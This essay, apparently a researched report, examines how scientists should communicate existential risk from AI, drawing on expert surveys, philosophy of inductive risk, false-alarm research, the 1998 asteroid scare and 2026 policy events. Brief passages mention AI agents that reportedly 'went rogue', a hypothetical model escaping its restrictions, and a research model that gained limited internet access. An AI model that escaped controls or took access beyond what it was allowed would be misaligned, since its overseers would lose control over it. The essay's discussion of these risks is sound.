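A scientist who warns about existential risk from AI has no past cases to count, so every probability is somebody's judgement. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects estimates by well-known figures, which range from below 0.01% for the sceptic Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Differences in what they mean by "doom" can hardly explain such a wide gap.

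What a scientist can responsibly say depends partly on what colleagues think, and two large surveys of AI researchers seem to have opposite results. In one, the typical researcher estimated a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. In the other, only 3% of researchers named existential risk as their main worry.

### The survey that asked for a probability

In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey answers of the 2,778 who took part. Each participant saw one of three questions, chosen at random, about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

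| Possible cause of extinction or disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers. A journalist could therefore accurately report the first row as either "5%" or "16%". Depending on the question, between 41% and 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more.

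The answers are also inconsistent. The median probability of extinction from losing control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI advances in general, even though the first is only one form of the second and so cannot be more likely. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so the wording probably explains the difference, perhaps because a named cause is easier to imagine. The forecasts of timing had a similar problem. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but when asked about every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.

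Grace and colleagues mention an even larger effect in another study, where college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the question. The graduates gave far lower figures after reading examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning. Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that an AI researcher who meant one in a million would probably type 0% or 1%, not 5%.

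The exact figures therefore deserve little trust. But however the question was worded, about half of the researchers who answered did not think the danger was negligible. Grace thinks the survey is mainly useful for showing this, because people had often claimed that nobody who worked in AI was worried.

### The survey that asked for one worry

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, distrusted questions that treat researchers as if they could foresee the future. In June and July 2024 they asked researchers to write down the "one thing" that most worried them about AI. They sorted 3,718 replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs. Existential risk was at 3.4%, below hype (5.1%) and the public's poor understanding of AI (5.4%).

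Both surveys can be right, because their questions differed. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and the chance of a flood of fake videos at nearly 100% might name the videos rather than extinction. The 2023 participants showed this pattern when Grace and colleagues asked them how much concern 11 possible problems deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six percent said that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other problem.

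The 3% also looks less like a sign that researchers are dismissive when compared with the other results, because almost all of the 51 categories got a small share. Bias got 4.5%, privacy 4.0% and environmental harm 1.3%, and few people would conclude from those figures that AI researchers think these problems are imaginary.

The result also depends on how the team divided the categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) were counted separately from existential risk, though some of those replies were about existential risk in the broad sense. The three categories total 8.4%, or less if some replies fell into more than one. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

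In a third study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) put both kinds of question to a panel of 272 experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then change their answers. The experts estimated a 21.5% chance of a catastrophe from AI's dangerous capabilities over five years if organisations took no new precautions. But only 21.6% of the whole panel listed dangerous capabilities among their top three concerns, and just 26.8% chose the most popular option, weapons and cyberattacks. Experts estimated probabilities only for the risks they knew well, so the 21.5% estimate did not come from the whole panel, but the study shows that a high estimate and a low ranking can occur together.

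Nobody should quote that 21.5% as a chance of extinction, because it covers any catastrophe with more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Hurricane Katrina caused losses that large in 2005. Saeri and colleagues, who used this definition, note that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of about 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

### Complaints about both surveys

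Several researchers told Scientific American that the 2023 survey leaned towards alarm (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Thomas Dietterich, the former AAAI president, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some required participants to assume machines would one day outperform humans at everything, and he doubted that most participants were analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam did take part, and regretted it because the questions included no explanation of how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed to AI Impacts' funding from groups that worry about existential risk.

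Dietterich's first objection applies to a question about the long-run effects of such machines, but the three extinction questions did not include that assumption. Van Erven's objection is stronger, because two people who both answer "5%" may be imagining different events. Grace concedes something similar in the *FAQ*. She thinks many participants may have had disempowerment in mind rather than literal extinction, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead.

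She has good evidence against the suspicion that worried people were more likely to take the survey. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and AI Impacts offered participants $50. Only about a tenth of them were particularly interested in the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Among those who had thought little or not at all about the subject, the median was still 5%.

Grace argues that O'Donovan's survey has worse problems. Participants received no payment, and she puts its response rate at 4%, compared with 15% for hers. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that counts everyone who started the survey. They used 4,260 responses from 99,516 invitations, or about 4.3%. They also acknowledge that people who choose to answer such surveys are unlikely to represent the field perfectly. More than three-quarters of their participants worked in universities or research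 organisations, so the survey is less informative about the companies that build the most capable systems.

There is little newer evidence. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, 35% of the researchers who answered a question about speed preferred slower progress and 38% preferred faster. Opinion may have shifted a lot, but the questions and respondents were different. Researchers still rely on the 2023 figures for the probability of existential catastrophe. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) uses them as the human baseline for the answers of 241 AI models. Those answers are not independent of human opinion, because the models learned from human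 writing, including arguments about the 2023 figures.

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, about 70% of researchers wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but 55% thought that people's concerns about future risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Together, these views resemble the research-only position, although AI Impacts did not ask whether scientists should warn the public.

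### How much evidence is enough

A scientist who knows all this still has to decide whether the evidence justifies speaking. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that science alone cannot settle such decisions. Evidence never proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want to be surer that a medicine contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting a hypothesis inductive risk.

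Rudner's point has a simple mathematical form. Let p be the probability that a danger is real, F the cost of a false alarm, and M the harm that a warning would prevent if the danger is real. Speaking up is then better on average when

p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

If M equals F, the scientist should speak only when the danger is more likely than not. If M is 99 times F, a probability above 1% is enough. This applies a version of the test for research and warnings to a single statement. But M includes only the harm that the warning would prevent, so even though extinction would be an immense loss, M could be small if nobody can do anything useful with the warning.

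Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists do not have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and let other people weigh the consequences. This seems to describe what Evan Hubinger did when he posted his estimate of more than 10%. But Rudner had foreseen this reply. A scientist who reports 10% has accepted that 10% is about right, and has had to decide when the evidence for it was good enough. That decision matters far more when experts' estimates run from almost zero to almost one than it does for a coin toss.

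Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 by showing that scientists make similar choices long before they state a conclusion. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of liver tissue from rats fed dioxin, a toxic chemical, and counted different numbers of tumours. A pathologist who worries more about missing a poison than about causing needless regulation may count more borderline cases as tumours. AI researchers face borderline cases too, such as whether OpenAI's agents "went rogue" in the summer of 2026 or merely took advantage of poor security.

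Douglas also argued that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not replace evidence. A large possible loss is a good reason to mention a danger that has a 5% chance of being real, but not to believe that the chance is 50%, or to say so because 5% might be ignored.

Gregor Betz, who defends the older ideal of value-free science, thinks scientists can mostly avoid the problem by hedging their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. On AI, a scientist might say that experts disagree enormously, that many consider extinction possible, and that no one can reliably calculate the odds. Saying this in public doesn't require much of a value judgement. But it may not move many listeners, and the decision to say it on the evening news instead of in a journal is itself a choice about consequences.

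### Honest and effective

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described this conflict in a 1989 interview with Discover magazine. He felt bound as a scientist to tell the whole truth, with every doubt and qualification. But he also wanted a better world, and for that he needed public support, which meant media coverage, frightening scenarios and simple statements with little mention of doubt. He said each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest", and he hoped that meant "being both".

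For years, critics quoted the passage, often without its last sentence, as proof that climate scientists approved of exaggeration. The rest of the passage is still uncomfortable to read, because a "balance" suggests trading some honesty for effect. Schneider's later advice was more useful. He recommended short public statements and metaphors that conveyed both urgency and uncertainty, backed by longer articles and books that gave the details.

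*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July letter from employees of frontier companies, comes fairly close to this. Its signatories write that a good future is "not guaranteed" and that it is hard to predict how much automated research will speed up AI. They see "a real risk" that AI's abilities will outrun people's understanding and control, and they make one specific request for tools to control the pace. They give no probability, so people with very different estimates could sign.

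A phrase like "a real risk" could mean 1% or 60%. In 2009, David Budescu and colleagues tested how readers understood sentences from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which defines phrases such as "very likely" numerically. Readers took the phrases to mean much less extreme probabilities than the panel intended, and they came closer to the intended meaning when the numbers appeared next to the words. A single number for AI risk would suggest too much precision, but a speaker could convey the doubt with a range, such as "most of my colleagues would say somewhere between nearly zero and 20%".

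Scientists can also mislead people by being too cautious. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues compared earlier climate projections with later observations and found that scientists had tended to err "on the side of least drama". Sea level, for example, had risen faster than the IPCC's central projections. Brysse and colleagues thought that scientists who value restraint and fear looking alarmist demand more evidence for dramatic conclusions than for mild ones. The pattern is not universal, since climate models have predicted global temperature fairly well.

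AI researchers have underestimated the speed of their own field. In 2023 they expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a famous open problem such as those with a Millennium Prize. AI did both in about three years. Misjudging AI's abilities doesn't mean that researchers also underestimate its danger, but it makes it hard to argue that scientists who worry must be exaggerating.

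### The case for leaving alarm to others

Many scientists think their job is to report evidence and leave alarm to politicians and campaigners. The public can't check most technical claims, so it has to trust the people who make them. A scientist who campaigns for a pause in AI development has a reason to present the evidence selectively, which gives listeners a reason to discount it. Once both sides of a dispute have their own scientists, voters may believe the side they already liked. The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. defended a moderate version of this view in 2007. He argued that scientists who want to influence policy should mostly act as "honest brokers" who explain a range of options instead of promoting one.

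Dietterich similarly wants society to fund research that carefully assesses each risk from AI, and he thinks a poll of hunches about extinction is a poor substitute.

Some evidence suggests that advocacy reduces trust in scientists less than they fear. In 2017 John Kotcher and colleagues showed 1,235 Americans one of several Facebook posts by a fictional climate scientist. Some posts only reported a finding, while others called for action. The scientist's credibility stayed about equally high except when he called for more nuclear power stations. Each person read only one post from a stranger, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of years of campaigning. It does suggest that the choice of policy may affect credibility more than having an opinion at all.

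The view also assumes that someone else will raise the alarm competently. In 2014, the people raising it were mostly Musk and Hawking. Reporting the evidence neutrally is also difficult when the most striking evidence is how worried the researchers are. If half of the engineers designing a bridge thought it had at least a 5% chance of collapsing, the people who cross it would want to know.

### What a quiet decade would prove

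Scientists who warn about AI take the chance of being wrong in public. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe within ten years at 5%, a second puts it at zero, and a third at 90%. Ten years then pass without such a catastrophe.

The forecaster who said zero gave a quiet decade a probability of 1, the one who said 5% gave it 0.95, and the one who said 90% gave it 0.1. The quiet decade therefore favours zero over 5% by only 1 to 0.95, but favours zero over 90% by 1 to 0.1. Someone who began with equal trust in the forecasters who said zero and 5% would now put the chance that the 5% forecaster was right at 48.7%, down from 50%. If they had instead been comparing zero with 90%, the chance that the 90% forecaster was right would fall from 50% to about 9%.

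If the risk stayed the same in every decade, about 45 decades without a catastrophe would be as strong evidence against the 5% forecast as one such decade would be against the 90% forecast. The 5% forecaster can therefore be wrong for centuries without anyone being able to tell. If a catastrophe does kill everyone, nobody will be left to recognise that the 5% forecaster was right to see some risk.

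This gives a modest forecaster good reason to state a probability and a time period. Jacob Coxon wrote that "AI could kill us all by the end of the decade", which is compatible with any outcome. But if everyone is still alive in 2030, many people will remember it as a false alarm. They may also lump together the people who said 5% and those who said 90%, because few listeners keep track of who predicted what.

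Forecasters can earn some credibility sooner by predicting the near future. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a group of forecasters, three-quarters of whom gave more than a 10% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, such as extinction, from human-level AI. Their median forecasts for tests of AI research ability in 2025 were mostly right. This is a reason to listen to them about how fast AI is improving, but they could still be wrong about how likely those outcomes are.

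### Tornado warnings

Tornado warnings offer the best evidence on how people react to repeated false alarms. On average, about three-quarters of American tornado warnings have been false alarms. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and reported in 2009 that more people died where false alarms had been more common. After allowing for other differences, an increase of one standard deviation in the false-alarm rate was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. This is consistent with people taking warnings less seriously after repeated false alarms.

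Later evidence is less clear. In 2019 JungKyu Rhys Lim and colleagues published surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States, who generally thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Their beliefs about false alarms were unrelated to the actual rate in their county, and that rate did not predict whether they said they took shelter. The surveys relied on what people said they did, whereas Simmons and Sutter counted deaths, so false alarms may do harm that people don't notice in themselves.

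In a 2015 experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn, participants decided whether to treat roads against ice after seeing forecasts that were sometimes wrong. More false alarms moderately reduced their trust in the advice. When the forecast included the probability of freezing, people followed the advice more often and made better decisions. People who understood that a 30% chance of ice meant it might not form had less reason to feel deceived when it didn't.

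The comparison with AI has limits. People in Oklahoma hear several tornado warnings a year, and each proves true or false within the hour, so they can learn how much to trust the warnings. Nobody will ever have that much practice with warnings of extinction. But the experiment supports giving an honest probability, even a rough one, over using words that imply certainty.

### The asteroid of 1998

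Astronomers faced the problem of a rare and possibly enormous disaster before AI researchers did. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the International Astronomical Union's clearing house for discoveries, announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would pass very close to Earth in October 2028. His best estimate of the distance was roughly 30,000 miles. He said that a collision was unlikely but possible, and news outlets around the world reported the story.

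The alarm lasted about a day. Astronomers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory found the asteroid in photographs from 1990, used them to calculate its path much more precisely, and estimated that it would miss Earth by about 600,000 miles. Two of their colleagues, Paul Chodas and Donald Yeomans, also showed that Marsden's own data had been enough to rule out a collision in 2028. He had announced the possibility before anyone had checked the calculation.

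Marsden rightly pointed out in his defense that his announcement had prompted the search for the old photographs that ended the scare. But a message to a few dozen specialists might have produced the same photographs without the headlines.

Astronomers then adopted rules. NASA asked the astronomers it funded to share their data and check each other's results before going public. In 1999 the International Astronomical Union began offering a voluntary review, in which specialists would examine a predicted impact within 72 hours. It also endorsed the Torino Scale, which combines the probability of an impact with its likely damage in a single number from 0 to 10. Astronomers softened the scale's wording in 2005, partly because the lower levels had frightened the public more than intended.

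These rules still allow bad news to be published. Early in 2025 astronomers put the chance that a smaller asteroid, 2024 YR4, would hit Earth in 2032 above 1%, the level at which an international warning network issues a notice. They published the odds throughout, explaining as the figure climbed to about 3% that such odds often rise before they fall sharply. Within days new observations had brought the figure close to zero, and nobody had to retract anything.

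### What a similar rule for AI would need

AI researchers could copy some of this for new evidence, such as a test in which a model escapes from its restrictions. Other specialists could look at the logs, try to repeat the result and publish their opinion within a few days. The short deadline matters because without one a company could delay an embarrassing result indefinitely by saying it was still under review. Reviewers should also publish their disagreements, which the 2009 AAAI panel failed to do.

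Access to evidence would be much harder to arrange for AI than for astronomy, where anyone with a good telescope can look for an asteroid. The evidence about the most capable AI systems is held by competing companies that sell them. In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered the public among the most vulnerable to AI's risks and developers among the most responsible for reducing them. If developers controlled the review, the public would have to rely on the companies' own account of the danger. Outside reviewers would therefore need a right to see the evidence, and employees who bring it to them would need protection.

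An AI equivalent of the Torino Scale would be even harder to create, partly because different kinds of harm are hard to compare. The top level of the Delphi study's five-point harm scale groups together a million deaths, $100 billion in losses and the global collapse of democracy, and Saeri and colleagues admit that these may not be equally bad. The Torino Scale also combines the chance of an impact with its energy, both of which astronomers can calculate. AI researchers can't calculate the chance of a catastrophe or its severity, so a single official number would mostly be the result of a vote presented as a measurement.

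Personal estimates of extinction risk can't go through a 72-hour review, because there is no calculation to check. A reasonable rule would instead require scientists who give a number in public to say what event it covers, over what period, and whether it assumes that governments and companies carry on as they are. They should also say whose number it is, how far other experts disagree, and what evidence would raise or lower it. Most of this fits into two or three sentences, and scientists could link to the rest, as Schneider recommended.

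No one could enforce such a rule on thousands of researchers with social media accounts, and a laboratory that tried might use it to silence critics. The astronomers' review was also voluntary, and it worked in a small profession whose members relied on each other's data and cared about their reputations. In AI, editors and broadcasters might have to help by asking what period a percentage covers, what it assumes and how widely opinions range before they put it in a headline.

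## Whether the public can slow AI development, and whether it has a right to decide

People who want to warn the public about existential risk from AI usually give one or both of two reasons. The practical reason is that safety research won't finish before companies build superintelligence, and only public pressure can make governments slow the companies down. The other reason is that people have a right to a say in whether anyone builds something that might kill them, even if their say makes nobody safer. Campaigners often use these reasons together, but either could be right without the other. Public pressure might save lives, for example, even if the public had no right to decide.

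### An argument about time

Much of the practical argument about slowing AI depends on whether safety research will be finished before companies build superintelligence. If the research needs ten more years and companies are four years away, governments have to delay superintelligence by at least six years. Nobody knows either number, and anyone who expects the research to be finished first sees no need for a slowdown.

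A campaign can also increase R. If it delays AI by two years but alienates so many researchers that their work takes three years longer, everyone is worse off.

A country acting alone may be able to delay AI development only for a limited time. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown. Amodei thought democracies could slow down only by the length of American companies' lead over Chinese ones, because Chinese projects would overtake anyone who slowed for longer. If that lead is one year, an American law gains at most a year unless China slows down too, however many Americans support the law. The limit may be higher if Chinese laboratories depend on copying American models.

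### MIRI's two changes of direction

MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute, has tried both doing research with little publicity and putting publicity ahead of research. From 2006, when it was still the Singularity Institute, it ran an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit. MIRI's *2013 in Review* dates its provisional decision to do less outreach to mid-2012, when talks to sell the conference began. In December 2012 it sold the conference to Singularity University, an education company, whose announcement (2012) described the institute as becoming more focused on research. Most of the proceeds went into a fund for a "Friendly AI team", according to the Singularity Institute's *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012). "Friendly AI" was its name for AI with humane values that stay stable as the system improves itself.

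MIRI (2013) gave two reasons for the change. It wasn't clear that more outreach would achieve much, and research centres at Oxford and Cambridge had begun to do the same work with a prestige that MIRI couldn't match. Neither reason was that outreach might frighten people. MIRI had also noticed that a clearly stated mathematical problem attracts mathematicians whatever they think of the danger. For example, Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medallist, read and commented on a draft result within hours of MIRI posting it.

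Open Philanthropy's *10 27 2013 conversation about MIRI strategy* records one participant's view that the fastest route to human-level AI was probably "some massive kluge" of machine learning and narrower programs. Such a system would look very different from one designed for safety from the start. This prediction was good, and discouraging for a group that hoped to work out the mathematics of a safe design first.

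MIRI moved to more engineering-heavy research in 2017, but by the end of 2020 Nate Soares, then its director, judged that this effort had "largely failed". In 2023 it turned back towards the public. MIRI (2024) confirmed that it now gave policy, communications and research on governance priority over technical work on alignment. Howe's *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap* describes the aim as persuading policymakers and the public to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

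MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and it had found the public more receptive than it expected. Yudkowsky's article in TIME calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the magazine's most visited page for a week. At a Senate forum later that year, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

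One dissenter at MIRI thought its real strength was research, and expected more from persuading laboratory leaders and government scientists than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. An outside critic predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence but would discourage people from doing technical research. Almost three years later, Congress has passed no law to slow frontier AI, so the dissenter seems to have been right about the timing. The critic's second prediction has less support, since in 2025 the field's main funder still saw more promising projects than it could fund.

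MIRI's influence is also hard to judge. Its communications team began 2024 with two people and hired three more. Howe writes that some members were disappointed by how little the team published that year, and that interview requests had fallen since 2023.

### From a letter to a bill

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. It called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and argued that such decisions should not belong to "unelected tech leaders". More than 30,000 people eventually signed, but no laboratory paused. In December 2023, AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* noted that Google had just announced its most capable model so far. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, started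 a new AI company the same year.

In October 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. The second condition would let the public block development even after scientists agreed it was safe, and only the public's right to decide can justify that.

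The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligence takes a similar approach. They announced it on 3 September 2026, five days before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. It would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to the announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, people who break the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty."

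Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill to ban artificial superintelligence on 23 September with endorsements from employees of AI companies. One of them, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the "most likely outcome" of the current path (Cappelletti, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach" (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026).

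### What voters support depends on the alternative

The day after Coxon resigned, the firm Data for Progress released a poll on the Sanders–Casar proposal. According to Common Dreams, a progressive news site, 68% of likely voters supported the proposal, as did 63% of Republicans. The pollsters had probably done most of their interviews before Coxon posted anything.

Two earlier polls covered similar policies. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement came with a survey, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) had voters choose between pairs of policies.

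| Date | People asked | Policy | For | Against, or for the alternative | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Immediate pause until AI is proven safe | just under two-thirds | not stated | Bryson Gillette |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on more powerful AI, instead of no regulation | 63% | 17% | AI Policy Institute |
| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Ban on more powerful AI, instead of mandatory standards | 21% | 66% | AI Policy Institute |
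| June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Mandatory standards, instead of no regulation | 78% | 8% | AI Policy Institute |
| Published 9 September 2026 | over 1,300 likely voters | Pause on advanced AI and permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% | 25% | Common Dreams |

A ban looks popular when the alternative is no rules at all, but unpopular when the alternative is mandatory safety standards. Data for Progress asked people only whether they supported the Sanders–Casar plan, so the 68% who said yes probably include many who would have preferred something milder. Similarly, in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 57% wanted to ban a local data centre when the alternative was one with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

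These organisations mostly want more regulation, so their wording needs scrutiny. But most respondents wanted some kind of control however the question was put. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight versions, and 82% agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show that it can be controlled. The polls are good evidence that Americans want binding rules, but weak evidence that they want a halt. They also measure opinions that few people act on.

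### What governments and companies have done

The public support shown in polls had not led to a federal law by early December 2026. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* on 16 September that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections. Republican senators then blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expects members of the next Congress to want strict rules but points out that any bill must survive Trump's veto. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes, and a policy that 68% of voters support can still fall far short of that.

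The states have done more. California already has a law on independent oversight of AI companies, and in September its governor ordered officials to carry it out faster. Florida went further by trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, but the attempt had not produced a law that slowed the company.

Companies and the White House have moved further than Congress, without new legislation. On 12 September Amodei published his essay, and within nine hours Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis had publicly agreed with it. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models later that month. On 29 September leading executives signed a safety accord with Trump, who had earlier called the warnings a "hoax". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's "SI Force" (Trump prefers "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence")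 then gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. It also describes three serious bills that would give a new federal regulator power to block dangerous models. One would require a licence before release, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford say would in effect make the administration's current practice law.

Public pressure probably helped slow AI development. Berkowitz suggests that the companies put safety first partly to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If so, the Sanders–Casar bill may have mattered even with no prospect of passing, because it made milder rules look attractive. But there were other causes. OpenAI said it paused because a research model had gained limited internet access. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July recognized the problem without prompting from a frightened public, though they may have needed public pressure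 to make their employers listen.

These commitments are also weaker than they sound. Altman said in ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) that "pacing" did not mean stopping and that progress would still be rapid. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition, profit and Trump among the obstacles. OpenAI's pause ended on 1 October, and any company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it chooses.

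AI also shows no sign yet of advancing more slowly. In November the independent evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Progress might have been even faster without the warnings. But the practical argument depends on gaining extra years, and so far its supporters can point to one short pause, several promises and some unfinished bills.

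A longer delay would almost certainly require China's help. Sanders compares the problem to negotiating nuclear treaties, as Ronald Reagan did with Mikhail Gorbachev. Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington the week the bill appeared. Axios reported that the United States afterwards announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents. The dialogue is a start, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

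### Why people might have a right to decide

Even if public pressure never delayed AI development by a single year, the argument from rights would still hold, because it doesn't depend on results. A surgeon needs a patient's consent even when the operation is clearly a good idea, and the patient may refuse for bad reasons. A company about to risk everyone's life seems to owe everyone at least what a surgeon owes a patient.

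People impose small risks on strangers without asking permission, for example by driving to work. We accept this because the risk is tiny, most of us benefit from cars, and an injured person can usually claim compensation. The philosopher Robert Nozick explored this last point in 1974, asking when people may impose risks on others if they pay for the harm. These three reasons don't work well for a serious chance of extinction from AI, because the risk isn't tiny, the builders gain far more than most people, and nobody would be left to compensate.

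Individual consent can't be the rule, because somebody among eight billion people will always refuse, which would make every new technology impossible. The right to decide has to be a share in a collective decision, so it matters who belongs to the collective. Sanders's announcement said that "people throughout the world" must determine humanity's future. But only the representatives of Americans, who make up about 4% of the world's population, can vote on a bill in Congress. Children, who have the most years to lose, can't vote either.

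If the public has a right to decide whether to slow AI development, it may decide not to. In the Bryson Gillette survey, 83% of adults called curing diseases a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. If AI could cure diseases, delaying it would also lead to deaths, and some of the sick might accept a risk that healthy people would refuse. Campaigners who appeal to the public's right to decide must therefore accept that they could lose the vote. In March 2026, Sanders used the same argument for a different policy, a moratorium on new data centres, when he called for "serious public debate and democratic oversight" (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*), though that process could also have led to more data centres.

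### Who decided in earlier cases

Scientists have occasionally had to ask whether their own work might harm everyone. AI Impacts collected several cases and found that the scientists generally preferred to keep the discussion among themselves.

| Case | Feared disaster | Who decided | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1942–45 | The atmosphere catches fire | A few scientists and officials | Almost nobody outside the project |
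| Recombinant DNA, 1973–75 | Deadly new germs | Biologists, then their main government funder | Other scientists, and the public through journalists |
| Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77 | The same | The city council, on the advice of residents | Anyone who attended or read about the hearings |
| Heavy-ion collider, 1999–2000 | The Earth is destroyed | The laboratory, on the advice of physicists | The public, after press reports |

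During the Second World War, some physicists on the American bomb project worried that one explosion might set off a chain reaction in the air and burn the whole planet. They calculated that it would not. Arthur Compton, who led part of the project, later told the writer Pearl Buck that he would have stopped if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical physicists, insisted that ignition had never been possible.

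With 2.3 billion people alive, Compton's limit implied about 7,000 expected deaths. He thought slavery under the Nazis would be better than ending humanity, but he was willing to run a very small risk to prevent Nazi victory. However, Germany surrendered more than two months before the first test in July 1945. Because of wartime secrecy, nobody told the public about the risk, so they could not ask whether it was still worth taking. If Bethe was right, the secrecy made them no less safe, but by the argument from rights, they should still have had a say.

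The biologists of the 1970s were more open. Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into bacteria that live in the human gut, but colleagues persuaded him not to. In 1974 a committee under Berg called for a moratorium on some experiments, and biologists kept to it even though many disagreed. At the Asilomar conference the next year, scientists, lawyers and policymakers agreed to let most of the work resume under strict rules. The organizers invited 12 journalists, possibly because the Watergate scandal had made people quick to suspect a cover-up. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, then made similar rules a condition of funding.

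The people who lived near the laboratories had no vote at Asilomar. In 1976, when Harvard wanted to build a laboratory for some of the riskier experiments, Mayor Alfred Vellucci of Cambridge held public hearings at city hall. The council asked for a three-month halt, which it later extended, and appointed a board of residents to study the question. The board, which included a nurse, a structural engineer and a former mayor who sold heating oil, spent months listening to scientists on both sides. In early 1977 it recommended letting the research go ahead with somewhat stricter precautions than the national ones, and the council wrote the recommendation into law. The biotechnology industry later developed in the city.

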